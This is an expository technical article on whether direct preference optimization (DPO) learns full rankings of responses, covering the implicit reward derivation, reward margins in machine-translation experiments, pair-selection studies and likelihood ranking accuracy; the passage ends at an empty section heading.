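# Whether direct preference optimization learns a ranking of responses: reward margins between the best, middle and worst outputs during training

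## What DPO's implicit reward is and how it orders three responses

Direct preference optimization (DPO) fine-tunes a language model on pairs of responses to the same prompt, with one response in each pair labeled "preferred". It raises the probability that the model assigns to preferred responses relative to the others. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, proposed it as a more direct way to achieve the goal of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, developers first train a reward model to score responses, and then train the language model to produce responses that score well. DPO does not use a separate reward model. It caught on quickly, and Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, lists Zephyr-β, Llama 3 Instruct and Tülu 3 among the models whose developers used DPO or a variant of it.

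The 2023 DPO paper is subtitled "Your Language Model is Secretly a Reward Model". A model trained with DPO defines a score for every response, called the implicit reward, which anyone with access to the model's probabilities can compute. Three responses to a prompt can therefore be ranked by implicit reward and compared with a ranking from outside the model, such as one based on human ratings or a translation metric. Researchers disagree about how well the two rankings match, partly because they measure different quantities under similar names.

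### From preference pairs to a loss

A DPO training example consists of a prompt $x$, a preferred response $y_w$ (the "winner") and a dispreferred response $y_l$ (the "loser"). The labels often come from people, but they can come from any ranking, because any ranking can be split into pairs. In an experiment on film reviews, Rafailov and colleagues sampled four continuations for each of 25,000 opening fragments, scored them with a sentiment classifier, and made six pairs from each group of four. A pair records which response won, but not how clearly. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (2025) argues that this discards useful information, and that annotators should also report the strength of a preference.

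DPO assumes that the labels follow the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. Each response has some hidden reward $r(x,y)$, and the chance that an annotator prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ is

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big),$$

where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the logistic function. Equal rewards give a chance of 50%. A difference of 1 gives 73%, and a difference of 2 gives 88%. Only the difference enters the formula, and the whole derivation turns on that.

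The other ingredient is the objective that RLHF maximises. Let $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ be the reference model, a frozen copy of the language model as it stood before preference training. RLHF looks for a model $\pi$ with high reward that stays close to the reference:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big).$$

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty for moving away from the reference model. Rafailov and colleagues used $\beta = 0.1$ by default and 0.5 for summarisation.

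This problem has an exact solution. The KL divergence is itself an average over responses from $\pi$, of $\log \pi/\pi_{\text{ref}}$, so both terms fit under one expectation. Dividing by $-\beta$ then turns the maximisation into a minimisation of

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} - \frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right] = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}\right].$$

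The denominator on the right is almost a probability distribution, except that its values do not sum to 1. Let $Z(x)$ be their sum over all responses. Dividing by it gives a proper distribution,

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta},$$

and the quantity to minimise becomes $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*) - \log Z(x)$. The second term does not depend on $\pi$. The first reaches its minimum, zero, exactly when $\pi = \pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ is the best model for the reward $r$.

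DPO runs this result backwards. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta\left(\log Z(x) + \log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right).$$

At first sight this looks useless, since $Z(x)$ is a sum over every text the model could write and nobody can compute it. But Bradley–Terry needs only the difference between two rewards. Both responses answer the same prompt, so the same $\beta\log Z(x)$ appears in both rewards and drops out when one subtracts. What remains contains only probabilities that a computer can evaluate. Putting the trainable model $\pi_\theta$ in place of $\pi^*$, and choosing its parameters to make the observed labels as likely as possible, yields the DPO loss:

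$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\Big[\log\sigma\big(\hat r(x,y_w) - \hat r(x,y_l)\big)\Big].$$

Each of the two terms inside $\sigma$ is an implicit reward, $\hat r(x,y) = \beta\big[\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x) - \log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big]$, which is $\beta$ times the logarithm of the ratio between the two models' probabilities for the response. The difference between the two rewards is the reward margin of the pair.

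Because of this cancellation, the data determine the reward only up to a constant for each prompt. If a response to one prompt has an implicit reward of 0.2 and a response to another has −0.2, we can't tell from these values which response is better. We can still compare responses to the same prompt, because the constant shifts all their rewards by the same amount and so preserves their order and the gaps between them.

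Writing the reward as a log-ratio does not, in principle, restrict how responses can be ordered. Rafailov and colleagues proved that if the reference model gives every response some probability, then each family of rewards that differ only by a constant for each prompt contains exactly one member of the form $\beta\log\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}}$. So for any order of three responses, with any gaps between them, some probability distribution has an implicit reward with that order and those gaps. Training may not find that distribution, since a real network cannot represent every distribution. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) constructs a case with one prompt, three responses and a single trainable parameter in which DPO reverses a preference.

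### The gradient and its weight

Write $m$ for the reward margin of a pair. The derivative of $-\log\sigma(m)$ with respect to $m$ is $-\sigma(-m)$, and the reference model is frozen, so it contributes nothing. The gradient of the loss is then

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\beta\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sigma(-m)\,\big(\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x) - \nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\big)\Big].$$

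The part in round brackets sets the direction of the update: up for the preferred response, down for the other. The factor $\sigma(-m)$, the gradient weight, sets how hard this particular pair pushes. A pair with a margin of 2 has a weight of 0.12, and a pair that the implicit reward has the wrong way round, with a margin of −2, has a weight of 0.88. So DPO spends most of its effort on the pairs it currently gets wrong or only just gets right. This matters in practice. When Rafailov and colleagues removed the weight, they found that the language model could degenerate. (The appendix of their paper prints the two rewards inside $\sigma$ in the opposite order, which would make the weight grow with the margin. The main text has it right, and Lambert's step-by-step derivation agrees with the main text.)

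At the first step the trained model and the reference model are identical. Every ratio is 1 and every implicit reward is 0, as *From r to Q* (Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues, 2024) also notes. Every margin is therefore 0, every weight is 0.5, and the loss on every pair is $\log 2 \approx 0.693$.

All responses start training with the same implicit reward. The reference model may assign one response a probability thousands of times higher than another, but the implicit reward subtracts that difference out. Any later order in the implicit rewards therefore comes from DPO training, whereas the model's raw probabilities start with an order inherited from the reference model.

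### Three responses on one scale

DPO's implicit reward assigns one number to each response, so it always produces a ranking, ties aside, and the interesting question is whether that ranking is the right one. Human preferences don't always form a ranking. For example, annotators can prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, and no assignment of numbers to the three responses can reproduce that cycle.

When annotators disagree, the "right" order of responses needs a definition. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) proves that with unlimited data, DPO's implicit reward orders responses by their Borda count, defined here as the probability that a randomly chosen annotator prefers the response to a randomly chosen alternative. The order therefore depends on the annotators and on the pool of alternatives. Most of what follows assumes a fixed external ranking and calls three responses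 best, middle and worst according to their places in it.

Reward margins between them add up:

$$\hat r_{\text{best}} - \hat r_{\text{worst}} = (\hat r_{\text{best}} - \hat r_{\text{middle}}) + (\hat r_{\text{middle}} - \hat r_{\text{worst}}).$$

The best-over-worst margin is the sum of the two adjacent margins, best over middle and middle over worst, because the middle reward cancels. If both adjacent margins are positive, the whole order is correct and the best-over-worst margin is larger than either of them. That larger margin follows from arithmetic, so it is not additional evidence that the model has learned the ranking. Mean margins over a set of prompts add up in the same way, but medians may not.

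Because margins add, training on adjacent pairs can also teach a model a comparison that never occurs in the data. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization for Neural Machine Translation with Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, tried a scheme that trains only on best-against-middle and middle-against-worst pairs. Any model that ranks both pairs correctly must also rank the best response above the worst. However, a model that ranks best above worst may still misplace the middle response. If the implicit rewards are 0.2 for the best response, 1.5 for the middle and −0.7 for the worst, the best-against-worst margin is 0.9, yet the middle response ranks above both. The adjacent margins are then −1.3 and 2.2, which also sum to 0.9.

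### A worked example

This example uses $\beta = 0.1$ and three responses with the log-probabilities below. A response's log-probability is the sum of the natural log-probabilities of its tokens, the word-sized pieces the model writes in, so values around −50 are normal for a short answer.

| Response | Reference model | After training | Change | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best | −60 | −58 | +2 | 0.2 |
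| Middle | −50 | −52 | −2 | −0.2 |
| Worst | −55 | −62 | −7 | −0.7 |

The implicit reward is $\beta$ times the change in a response's log-probability from the reference model. It orders the three responses correctly, with margins of 0.4 for best over middle, 0.5 for middle over worst, and 0.9 for best over worst. Under Bradley–Terry, these correspond to preference probabilities of 60%, 62% and 71%. The gradient weights for the three pairs have fallen from 0.5 to 0.40, 0.38 and 0.29.

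The rewards scale with $\beta$. The same changes in log-probability at $\beta = 0.7$, which Yang and colleagues use for most of their main results, would give rewards of 1.4, −1.4 and −4.9, so comparing raw margins between runs with different $\beta$ makes little sense. The margins alone are also not enough to tell whether any response became more probable. If training had moved the three log-probabilities to −65, −59 and −69, all three responses would have become less probable, and the adjacent margins would still be 0.4 and 0.5.

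In the "after training" column, the middle response has a log-probability of −52 and the best response −58, so the trained model is still about 400 times as likely to write the middle one ($e^6 \approx 403$). Before training, it was about 22,000 times as likely. The reward margin between the two responses is now 0.4. For them to be equally likely, training would have to make up the full 10 units of log-probability that separated them in the reference model, which at $\beta = 0.1$ means a margin of 1.0.

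### Training on whole rankings

Nothing forces DPO to work on pairs. The Plackett–Luce model extends Bradley–Terry to rankings of any length by treating a ranking as a series of choices: an annotator picks the top response from the full set, then the next from those that remain, and so on. For three responses,

$$P(\text{best} \succ \text{middle} \succ \text{worst}) = \frac{e^{r_{\text{best}}}}{e^{r_{\text{best}}} + e^{r_{\text{middle}}} + e^{r_{\text{worst}}}} \cdot \frac{e^{r_{\text{middle}}}}{e^{r_{\text{middle}}} + e^{r_{\text{worst}}}}.$$

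With two responses, the formula reduces to Bradley–Terry. Rafailov and colleagues derived the version of DPO for the general formula in an appendix. They substitute the implicit reward for $r$ as before, and the prompt constant again cancels because it multiplies the numerator and denominator of every fraction by the same factor. The loss is the negative logarithm of the product of these fractions. In the worked example, the implicit rewards give the correct full ranking a probability of 0.30, up from 1/6 at the start of training, when all six orders are equally likely.

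Lambert says that practitioners use the Plackett–Luce version of DPO far less than the pairwise one. However, *Learning to Rank Caption Chains for Video-Text Alignment* (2026) applies it to ranked chains of video captions, and *Distributionally Robust Listwise Preference Optimization* (2026) builds on it to handle rankings that may contain errors. The implicit reward is the same function of the probabilities in both versions, so the Plackett–Luce loss changes the information that training uses about the middle response, but not what the score means.

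### Two kinds of accuracy

Reward accuracy is the share of pairs in which the preferred response has the higher implicit reward. It requires no extra computation during training, and the sample code in the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) returns it alongside the loss. That code counts a tie as a failure, while Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, count it as half a success. The choice matters only at the very start of training, when every pair is a tie and accuracy is 0% under the first convention and 50% under the second.

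Likelihood ranking accuracy is the share of pairs in which the trained model gives the preferred response the higher probability. It does not use the reference model. In *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024) chose this measure, which they call "ranking accuracy", because people sample text from the trained model, not from the ratio of its probabilities to the reference model's.

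In the worked example, reward accuracy is 3 out of 3 pairs, but likelihood ranking accuracy is 2 out of 3 because the model still assigns a higher probability to the middle response than to the best. The reference model's likelihood ranking accuracy was 1 out of 3. Training corrected the order of the best and worst responses by raising the best response's log-probability from −60 to −58 and lowering the worst's from −55 to −62.

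Chen and colleagues' reason for preferring likelihoods has some support. Razin and colleagues trained an implicit reward model, with the same loss as DPO, to tell Hamiltonian cycles (routes through a graph that visit every point once and return to the start) from other orderings of the points. Its reward accuracy on unseen graphs was 99.3%, but it did not produce a single correct cycle when used to generate them. Their theory explains both results. A reward margin of $\delta$ between correct and incorrect responses is possible even if the total probability of correct responses grows by no more than a factor of $e^{\delta/\beta}$. For a margin of 0.4 at $\beta = 0.1$, that factor is about 55, so correct responses that start with a minute probability can remain very unlikely.

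However, a response's likelihood also depends on its length. Every additional token lowers the probability, so a long, good response can be less likely than a short, bad one. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this and report their results with and without a correction for length. They do not recommend the measure as a test of how good a model is.

With three or more responses, a test can also require the whole order to be correct, as Chen and colleagues do for a dataset with four responses per prompt. This is much stricter than counting correctly ordered pairs. Random guessing orders half of all pairs correctly on average, but it gets the full order of three responses right only one time in six, and of four only one time in 24.

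All of these measures ignore the size of the margins, so a margin of 0.01 counts as much as a margin of 10. Sun and Shen (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, argue that this doesn't matter for a reward model, because its scores only need to preserve the true order of the responses, not the distances between them.

These definitions have led to three views of what DPO learns. Yang and colleagues argue that it learns the external ranking, citing reward margins that stay positive and mostly grow during training. Chen and colleagues argue that it does not, because preference-trained models often keep the reference model's incorrect ordering of likelihoods. The third view is that DPO can learn the order of responses without learning how far apart they are in quality. *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025) reports this for a variant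 of DPO whose margins are only nonlinearly related to the true differences in quality.

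## The case that DPO learns the ranking: translation experiments with best, middle and worst outputs

The best evidence that DPO learns a ranking comes from machine translation. Yang and colleagues had a full external ranking for every set of translations. They trained on the best, middle and worst translations in each set, then measured reward margins on sentences outside the training data. They explicitly aimed to teach the model to rank, writing that if training succeeds, it "will have learned to rank translations consistently with MBR decoding".

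### Ranking translations by consensus

Minimum Bayes risk (MBR) decoding chooses a translation by consensus. The model samples several translations of the same sentence, and the winner is the one that most resembles the others on average. Mistakes tend to differ from sample to sample, so a translation that agrees with many others is likely to be a good one. If $H$ is the set of samples and $u(y', y)$ measures how similar $y$ is to $y'$, the score of $y$ is

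$$S(y) = \frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{y'\in H} u(y', y),$$

and sorting the samples by this score gives the MBR ranking. Yang and colleagues measure similarity with BLEURT, a neural network trained on human ratings to judge how close a translation is in meaning to a reference translation. In MBR, the other samples play the part of the reference.

Suppose BLEURT scores the similarity of samples A and B at 0.8, B and C at 0.6, and A and C at 0.5. Excluding each sample's similarity to itself, the average is 0.70 for B, 0.65 for A and 0.55 for C. MBR therefore ranks them B, A, C without using a human translation.

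MBR decoding takes a lot of computation because it generates many samples for every new sentence and compares each sample with all the others. Yang and colleagues wanted to do this work once, on a training set, and use DPO to train the model on the results.

An MBR ranking only approximates translation quality, and it is much more reliable at its two ends than in between. Yang (2023), in *Multilingual Models in Neural Machine Translation*, the Cambridge master's thesis behind the paper, compared MBR rankings with BLEURT scores computed against human translations. With 8 samples per sentence, the two disagreed on 3.5% of best–worst pairs and 22.8% of all pairs. With 32 samples, disagreement fell to 0.2% on best–worst pairs but only to 20.7% on all pairs. In one example, the Chinese source says a helicopter arrived to carry out a rescue. MBR chose a translation in which the helicopter "arrived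 to help", although another sample mentioned the rescue and was closer to the human translation.

In these experiments, DPO trains the model to reproduce the MBR ranking, including its errors. A model that did this perfectly could still rank about a fifth of the pairs differently from a human translator.

### Four ways to pick the pairs

A ranked list of 8 translations contains 28 pairs, and training on all of them takes a lot of compute. Yang and colleagues tried four schemes that need less, shown below for 8 translations with rank 1 as the best.

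| Scheme | Pairs (winner, loser) | Pairs per sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Best and worst | (1, 8) | 1 |
| Best, middle and worst | (1, 4), (4, 8) | 2 |
| Consecutive | (1, 2), (2, 3), … (7, 8) | 7 |
| Consecutive with a stride of 2 | (1, 3), (3, 5), (5, 7) | 3 |

The stride is used so that DPO doesn't have to separate translations of nearly equal rank. Some translations next to each other in the ranking hardly differ, and two identical samples have a reward margin of zero whatever the model learns.

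Yang and colleagues trained BLOOMZ and BLOOMZ-mt, two multilingual language models with 7.1 billion parameters each. The second had extra training on translation. They took source sentences from the 2020 test sets of WMT, an annual machine translation competition, without using the human translations. They sampled 8, 16 or 32 translations per sentence at a temperature of 0.7, ranked them, and trained for one pass through the resulting pairs. The main results use best–middle–worst pairs and $\beta = 0.7$. The Chinese–English set has 2,000 sentences, so the main run in that direction used only about 4,000 pairs.

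### Rising margins and better translations

Yang and colleagues plot the reward margin during three Chinese–English training runs. Together, the runs cover both models, as well as the best–middle–worst and strided schemes. In all three, the margin stays positive and grows, with some fluctuations.

These curves are better evidence than training curves usually are. In a one-epoch run, each pair comes up once. DPO code normally logs the margin from the same forward pass that computes the loss, before the model has learned from that pair. If Yang and colleagues logged it this way, a rising curve means that training on earlier pairs improved the margins on later ones. (It isn't quite a clean test, because the two pairs from one sentence share their middle response.)

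The held-out test removes that doubt. Yang and colleagues sampled and ranked translations of the WMT18 Chinese–English sentences, formed best–middle–worst pairs, and computed their reward margins at five points from the start of training to the end. The median margin rose throughout. Implicit rewards don't inherit an order from the reference model, so the model must have learned something about which translations MBR ranks higher, and what it learned applied to new sentences.

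The translations improved too. Yang and colleagues generated them with beam search, a standard method that looks for a high-probability output by keeping a few promising partial translations at each step. In the first version of the paper, DPO raised the BLEURT scores of these translations by 2.7 to 8.6 points across five test sets and both models. After DPO, BLOOMZ-mt with beam search outscored the original model with 32-sample MBR decoding on four of the five sets. The method therefore worked if the aim was to get the benefit of MBR without its extra computation.

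These scores are open to doubt because BLEURT both ranked the training pairs and graded the results. Yang and colleagues therefore also report BLEU, an older metric that counts the words and phrases a translation shares with a human one. The doubt was justified at $\beta = 0.1$, where BLEURT rose from 60.3 to 64.5 but BLEU fell from 16.4 to 9.9, and the model tended to repeat itself. At $\beta = 0.7$, BLEURT still rose to 63.3 and BLEU was unchanged at 16.4.

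The revised version, which Yang and colleagues published at the 2024 NAACL conference, reports that both models improved in BLEU on all six test sets. For BLOOMZ on WMT21 Chinese–English, BLEU rose from 15.8 to 17.2, whereas 32-sample MBR decoding with the original model scored 12.6. However, a third model, a BLOOMZ-mt that had already been trained further on human translations, fell from 44.2 to 27.3 BLEU on French–English after DPO because it kept generating text after the translation should have ended.

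### What a pooled margin can hide

This evidence supports the claim that DPO learned to prefer higher-ranked translations. Showing that it learned the full ranking also requires evidence about the middle response. The published plots pool the best-over-middle and middle-over-worst margins, which removes most of that information.

Because the two adjacent margins add up to the best-over-worst margin, the average of all the pooled margins is half of the average best-over-worst margin. It would be the same if the middle translation had the highest or lowest reward of the three. Consecutive pairs have the same problem because their margins also form a chain. With a stride of 2 and 8 samples, for example, the average depends only on the rewards of ranks 1 and 7. A moving average over training steps adds some noise, because the pairs from one sentence may fall in different windows, but it still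 doesn't show where the rewards of the middle outputs fall.

Medians don't add up in this way, but they can also mislead. Suppose every held-out sentence had adjacent margins of −1.3 and 2.2, like the earlier example of a misplaced middle response. The mean and median of the pooled margins would both be 0.45, with the median conventionally taken as the average of the two central values. If all the rewards grew in proportion during training, both statistics would rise steadily even though the order was wrong for every sentence.

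More generally, if a share $p$ of the pooled margins is positive, then at least $2p - 1$ of the sentences must have both adjacent margins positive, which puts all three outputs in the right order. A positive median implies only that $p$ is about a half or more, which doesn't guarantee that any sentence has the right order. If three quarters of the margins were positive, at least half of the sentences would have the right order, against one in six by chance. The lower quartile of the held-out distribution would therefore be more useful than its median.

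The extreme version of this possibility is unlikely, because best–middle–worst training includes both adjacent pairs in the loss. Margins of −1.3 and 2.2 give an average loss of 0.82, which is worse than the starting value of 0.69, so training would move away from such a state. Milder errors are harder to rule out. A best-over-middle margin of −0.1 and a middle-over-worst margin of 1.0 give an average loss of 0.53, while an even split of the same total gives 0.49. A run in that state would have a clearly positive margin and a loss well below its starting value, even though it ranked the middle translation slightly above the best.

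Yang and colleagues report nothing to suggest that this happened. But ruling it out would require separate curves for the two adjacent margins, or a count of the sentences with all three translations in the correct order. It would also help to know where the middle translation ends up when a model trains only on best–worst pairs.

Yang did not use the best–middle–worst scheme in the thesis. The closest scheme there adds the beam-search translation as an anchor between the best and worst samples and trains on all three resulting pairs. The figures listed in the thesis include the margin during training, the rewards of winning and losing translations, and the distribution of margins on held-out pairs, but none of them gives margins by rank.

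In the paper, Yang and colleagues take the rising margin curves to suggest that the model learns to put more probability on winning translations. But in the thesis, Yang had found that DPO training made the winning translation less likely than it was under the reference model, and added a second term to the loss to counteract this. The two statements are about different experiments, but a growing margin is compatible with either outcome.

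### Consecutive pairs did worst

If DPO learned rankings well, one might expect consecutive pairs to be the best training data. They cover every step of the list, while best–worst pairs leave out everything in between. The translation scores point the other way. These are BLEURT scores on WMT21 Chinese–English from the first version of Yang and colleagues' paper, by number of samples per sentence:

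| Scheme | 8 samples | 16 samples | 32 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best and worst | 63.3 | 63.9 | 63.9 |
| Best, middle and worst | 63.9 | 64.2 | 63.6 |
| Consecutive with a stride | 62.3 | 63.5 | 62.9 |

The revised version adds plain consecutive pairs, which do worst. With 32 samples, training on them gives a score of 60.4, against 63.9 for best–worst pairs, even though they supply 31 pairs per sentence instead of one. The score before DPO was 59.6 for BLOOMZ and 60.3 for BLOOMZ-mt, so consecutive pairs gained less than one point whichever model was used. The first version's caption names BLOOMZ, but the 63.9 for best–middle–worst pairs with 8 samples matches the main result for BLOOMZ-mt.

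In the first version of the paper, Yang and colleagues call the run with the highest score in the table, 64.2, an outlier because it produced repetitive outputs even with large values of $\beta$. BLEURT evidently doesn't penalize repetition much, so a lead of a few tenths of a point means little. Without that run, adding the middle translation to best–worst training raised the score by 0.6 with 8 samples and lowered it by 0.3 with 32.

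Consecutive pairs may have failed for at least two reasons. DPO may have been unable to learn the fine order, perhaps because there was little consistent order to learn. The MBR order conflicted with the human reference on more than a fifth of all pairs, and presumably did so more often for neighbours, whose scores are closest. Or DPO may have learned the fine order, but knowing whether the 17th translation beats the 18th doesn't help a model produce a good first one. Translation scores can't show which explanation is right. Beam search uses the model's probabilities and returns one output, so the score measures the quality of that output and gives very little information about how the implicit reward orders the other candidates.

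Best–worst training, which uses no middle translations, raised BLEURT about as much as best–middle–worst training did. The improvement in BLEURT is therefore weak evidence that the model has learned to rank the middle translation between the best and worst.

### Newer evidence on which pairs to use

Later work on chat models tests the choice of pairs much more thoroughly. In *Finding the Sweet Spot*, Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025) sampled 200 responses to each prompt and scored them with a reward model. From each set they took seven responses: the highest- and lowest-scoring, and those closest to the mean and to one and two standard deviations above and below it. These seven make 21 kinds of pair, and Xiao and colleagues trained a separate model on each kind from each of four starting models, for 84 runs in all.

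They evaluated the results on AlpacaEval 2, where a judge model compares responses to 805 questions with those of a fixed opponent. The table gives win rates in percent, adjusted for response length, for four of the 21 pairings. The winner comes first in each column heading.

| Starting model | Before DPO | Highest over mean | Mean over lowest | Highest over lowest | Highest over +2 SD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
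| Llama-3-8B, base | 7.5 | 17.8 | 11.7 | 16.8 | 10.6 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 23.8 | 47.7 | 37.7 | 43.1 | 25.9 |
| Mistral-7B, base | 6.9 | 17.3 | 9.5 | 15.9 | 8.0 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 17.6 | 28.9 | 23.1 | 33.5 | 19.8 |

The last column is the closest parallel to consecutive pairs, and it shows the same pattern. Training to separate the two top-ranked responses barely improved on the starting model. Other neighbouring pairs did somewhat better, but for Llama-3-8B-Instruct none exceeded 36%, while the best pairing reached 48.2%.

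In a best–middle–worst scheme, training on best-over-middle pairs beat training on middle-over-worst pairs by between 6 and 10 points for all four models. This makes sense if the quality of the preferred response matters most, since a middle-over-worst pair trains the model to prefer a mediocre response. Xiao and colleagues did find that win rates rose with the score of the preferred response, provided that the rejected response was well chosen. The best choice for the rejected response was the one scoring two standard deviations below the mean, rather than the lowest-scoring one.

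Tsai, Nanda and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences*, appear at first to contradict this. Their method alternates between sampling new responses and training on them with the DPO loss. GPT-4o rates each response from 0 to 6, and a pair is used for training only if its ratings differ by a set minimum. They tested minimums from 1 to 5 with Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. The number of pairs fell from 148,764 at a minimum of 1 to 1,815 at a minimum of 5, but the length-adjusted win rate stayed between 36.6% and 39.0%, peaking at a minimum of 3.

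The two results conflict less than they seem to. When Tsai and colleagues set a minimum gap of 1, they still included every pair with a gap of 2 or more, and in that run winners averaged 5.78 and losers 3.70. They therefore show that adding narrow pairs to wide ones does little harm, whereas Xiao and colleagues trained on narrow pairs alone. The 2026 sweep is also weaker evidence because Tsai and colleagues made each run only once, in 2024, and changing the minimum altered the number and mix of pairs as well as the gap.

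Win rates and translation scores measure outputs, but Xiao and colleagues also recorded a quantity closer to the margin: the training loss for the six pairings in which the highest-scoring response wins. The loss on a pair with margin $m$ is $\log(1 + e^{-m})$. Because this function is convex, an average loss of $L$ implies an average margin of at least $-\log(e^{L} - 1)$, which is positive when $L$ is below 0.69. An average loss of 0.4 implies an average margin of at least 0.71. The loss fell furthest when the loser was the lowest-scoring response. It stagnated when the loser was two standard deviations above the mean, which Xiao and colleagues attribute to the difficulty of telling the two responses apart. That favours the first explanation for the failure of consecutive pairs, at least near the top of the list. The loss curves still don't show margins by rank, because each comes from a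 different model trained on a single kind of pair.

Xiao and colleagues' results are a reason to be careful with Yang and colleagues' claim that larger margins mean a model has learned the preferences better. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct trained on highest-over-lowest pairs, drawing more samples per prompt made the pairs more extreme and lowered the training loss. The win rate rose from 45.2% with 5 samples to 46.9% with 20, then fell to 43.0% with 60 and 42.0% with 400.

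## The case that DPO does not learn the ranking: likelihoods that keep the reference model's order

Chen and colleagues looked at the probabilities of responses rather than the implicit reward tracked in the translation experiments, and reached the opposite conclusion. They found that a model trained on preferences mostly keeps the order of likelihoods it started with, even for its own training pairs. They tested open models, trained several of their own, and proved a short theorem about why the order is hard to change.

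### Open models score close to chance

The AlpacaFarm validation set is the most informative of their six datasets because four people voted on each pair. The table gives likelihood ranking accuracy in percent for two DPO models and for the models they started from. "Ideal" is the accuracy a model would reach if it minimised the DPO loss perfectly on the annotators' true preferences.

| Model | Raw, before DPO | Raw, after DPO | Raw, ideal | Length-normalised, before | Length-normalised, after | Length-normalised, ideal |
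|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 41.5 | 42.1 | 99 | 54.5 | 54.3 | 98 |
| Tülu-2-7B | 41.9 | 42.1 | 99 | 53.2 | 53.4 | 97 |

The raw accuracies are below the 50% that guessing would give, partly because annotators tend to prefer longer responses, which have lower likelihoods. Dividing each log-probability by the response's length brings the accuracies to just above chance. With or without this adjustment, DPO changed them by less than one point.

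One dataset of synthetic instructions is only an apparent exception, because the likelihoods already ranked most of its pairs correctly before DPO. With length normalisation, Zephyr-7B ranks 95.1% of the pairs correctly after DPO, compared with 94.3% before. GPT-2, a small model from 2019 with no preference training, ranks 81.5% correctly.

The ideal comes from a short calculation. If a share $\alpha$ of annotators prefers $y_w$, the average DPO loss over their votes is $-\alpha\log\sigma(m) - (1-\alpha)\log\sigma(-m)$, where $m$ is the reward margin. Its derivative is $\sigma(m) - \alpha$, so the loss is lowest when $\sigma(m) = \alpha$. Writing the margin out in terms of probabilities gives

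$$\log\frac{\pi^*(y_w\mid x)}{\pi^*(y_l\mid x)} = \log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)} + \frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}.$$

The perfectly trained model's log-ratio between two responses is the reference model's log-ratio plus a correction that depends on the vote. With a 3–1 vote and $\beta = 0.1$, the correction is 11 nats. A nat is one unit of natural log-probability, so a difference of 5 nats makes one response about 148 times as likely as another. If the reference model favours the losing response by more than 11 nats, even perfect training leaves the pair in the wrong order.

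The ideal figures in the table are probably too high. Developers don't always publish $\beta$, so Chen and colleagues computed the ideal accuracy at five values from 0.01 to 10 and took the median. Ideal accuracy never falls as $\beta$ gets smaller, so the median is the result at $\beta = 1$. At that value, a 3–1 vote corrects an error of up to 1.1 nats in the reference model, and a unanimous vote, which they enter as about 1,000 to 1, corrects up to 6.9. A raw accuracy of 99% would then mean that the reference model is hardly ever wrong by more than 7 nats, yet for another dataset they show pairs where it is wrong by over 400. At $\beta = 0.1$, the same votes correct up to 11 and 69 nats, so a large gap between real and ideal accuracy probably remains, but its size is uncertain.

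The closest test to a ranking of best, middle and worst uses UltraFeedback, where GPT-4 rated four responses to each prompt. A model is correct only if its likelihoods put all four in the order of those ratings, which would happen 4.2% of the time by chance. The 14 models in the published results score between 1.2% and 1.8% on raw likelihoods, and between 2.1% and 3.5% with length normalisation. Zephyr-7B has the highest score on both measures, up from 1.5% and 2.7% before DPO.

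These scores are below chance, so the strictness of the test can't explain them. Length can account for some of the shortfall in the raw scores, but the normalised scores suggest that per-token likelihood slightly favours the worse responses in this dataset.

### Pairs that stay in the wrong order during training

Nobody trained the open models on AlpacaFarm's pairs, so perhaps DPO taught them the order of their own training pairs but this didn't carry over to new ones. Chen and colleagues tested this by training GPT-2, Pythia 2.8B and Llama 2 7B with DPO, three times each with different random seeds. They used pairs of chatbot responses from Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, which crowdworkers had labeled, and tracked how the models ordered a sample of 1,000 training pairs throughout training.

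In the Pythia 2.8B run they describe in detail, less than 10% of the pairs that began in the wrong order had flipped by the point of lowest validation loss. That point usually came at the end of the first pass through the data. Many more pairs flipped only if training continued long after the model had begun to overfit. They report that the main results held across the other eight runs, which they show as plots without giving the share of flipped pairs.

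Meanwhile, the loss kept falling and the reward margins kept growing, even for pairs that stayed in the wrong order. The only exception was the small group of pairs that began in the right order and lost it. So DPO was raising the winner's likelihood relative to the loser's for almost all pairs, as it should, but most of the pairs that started in the wrong order began with a gap too large for it to close.

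### How low the loss must go

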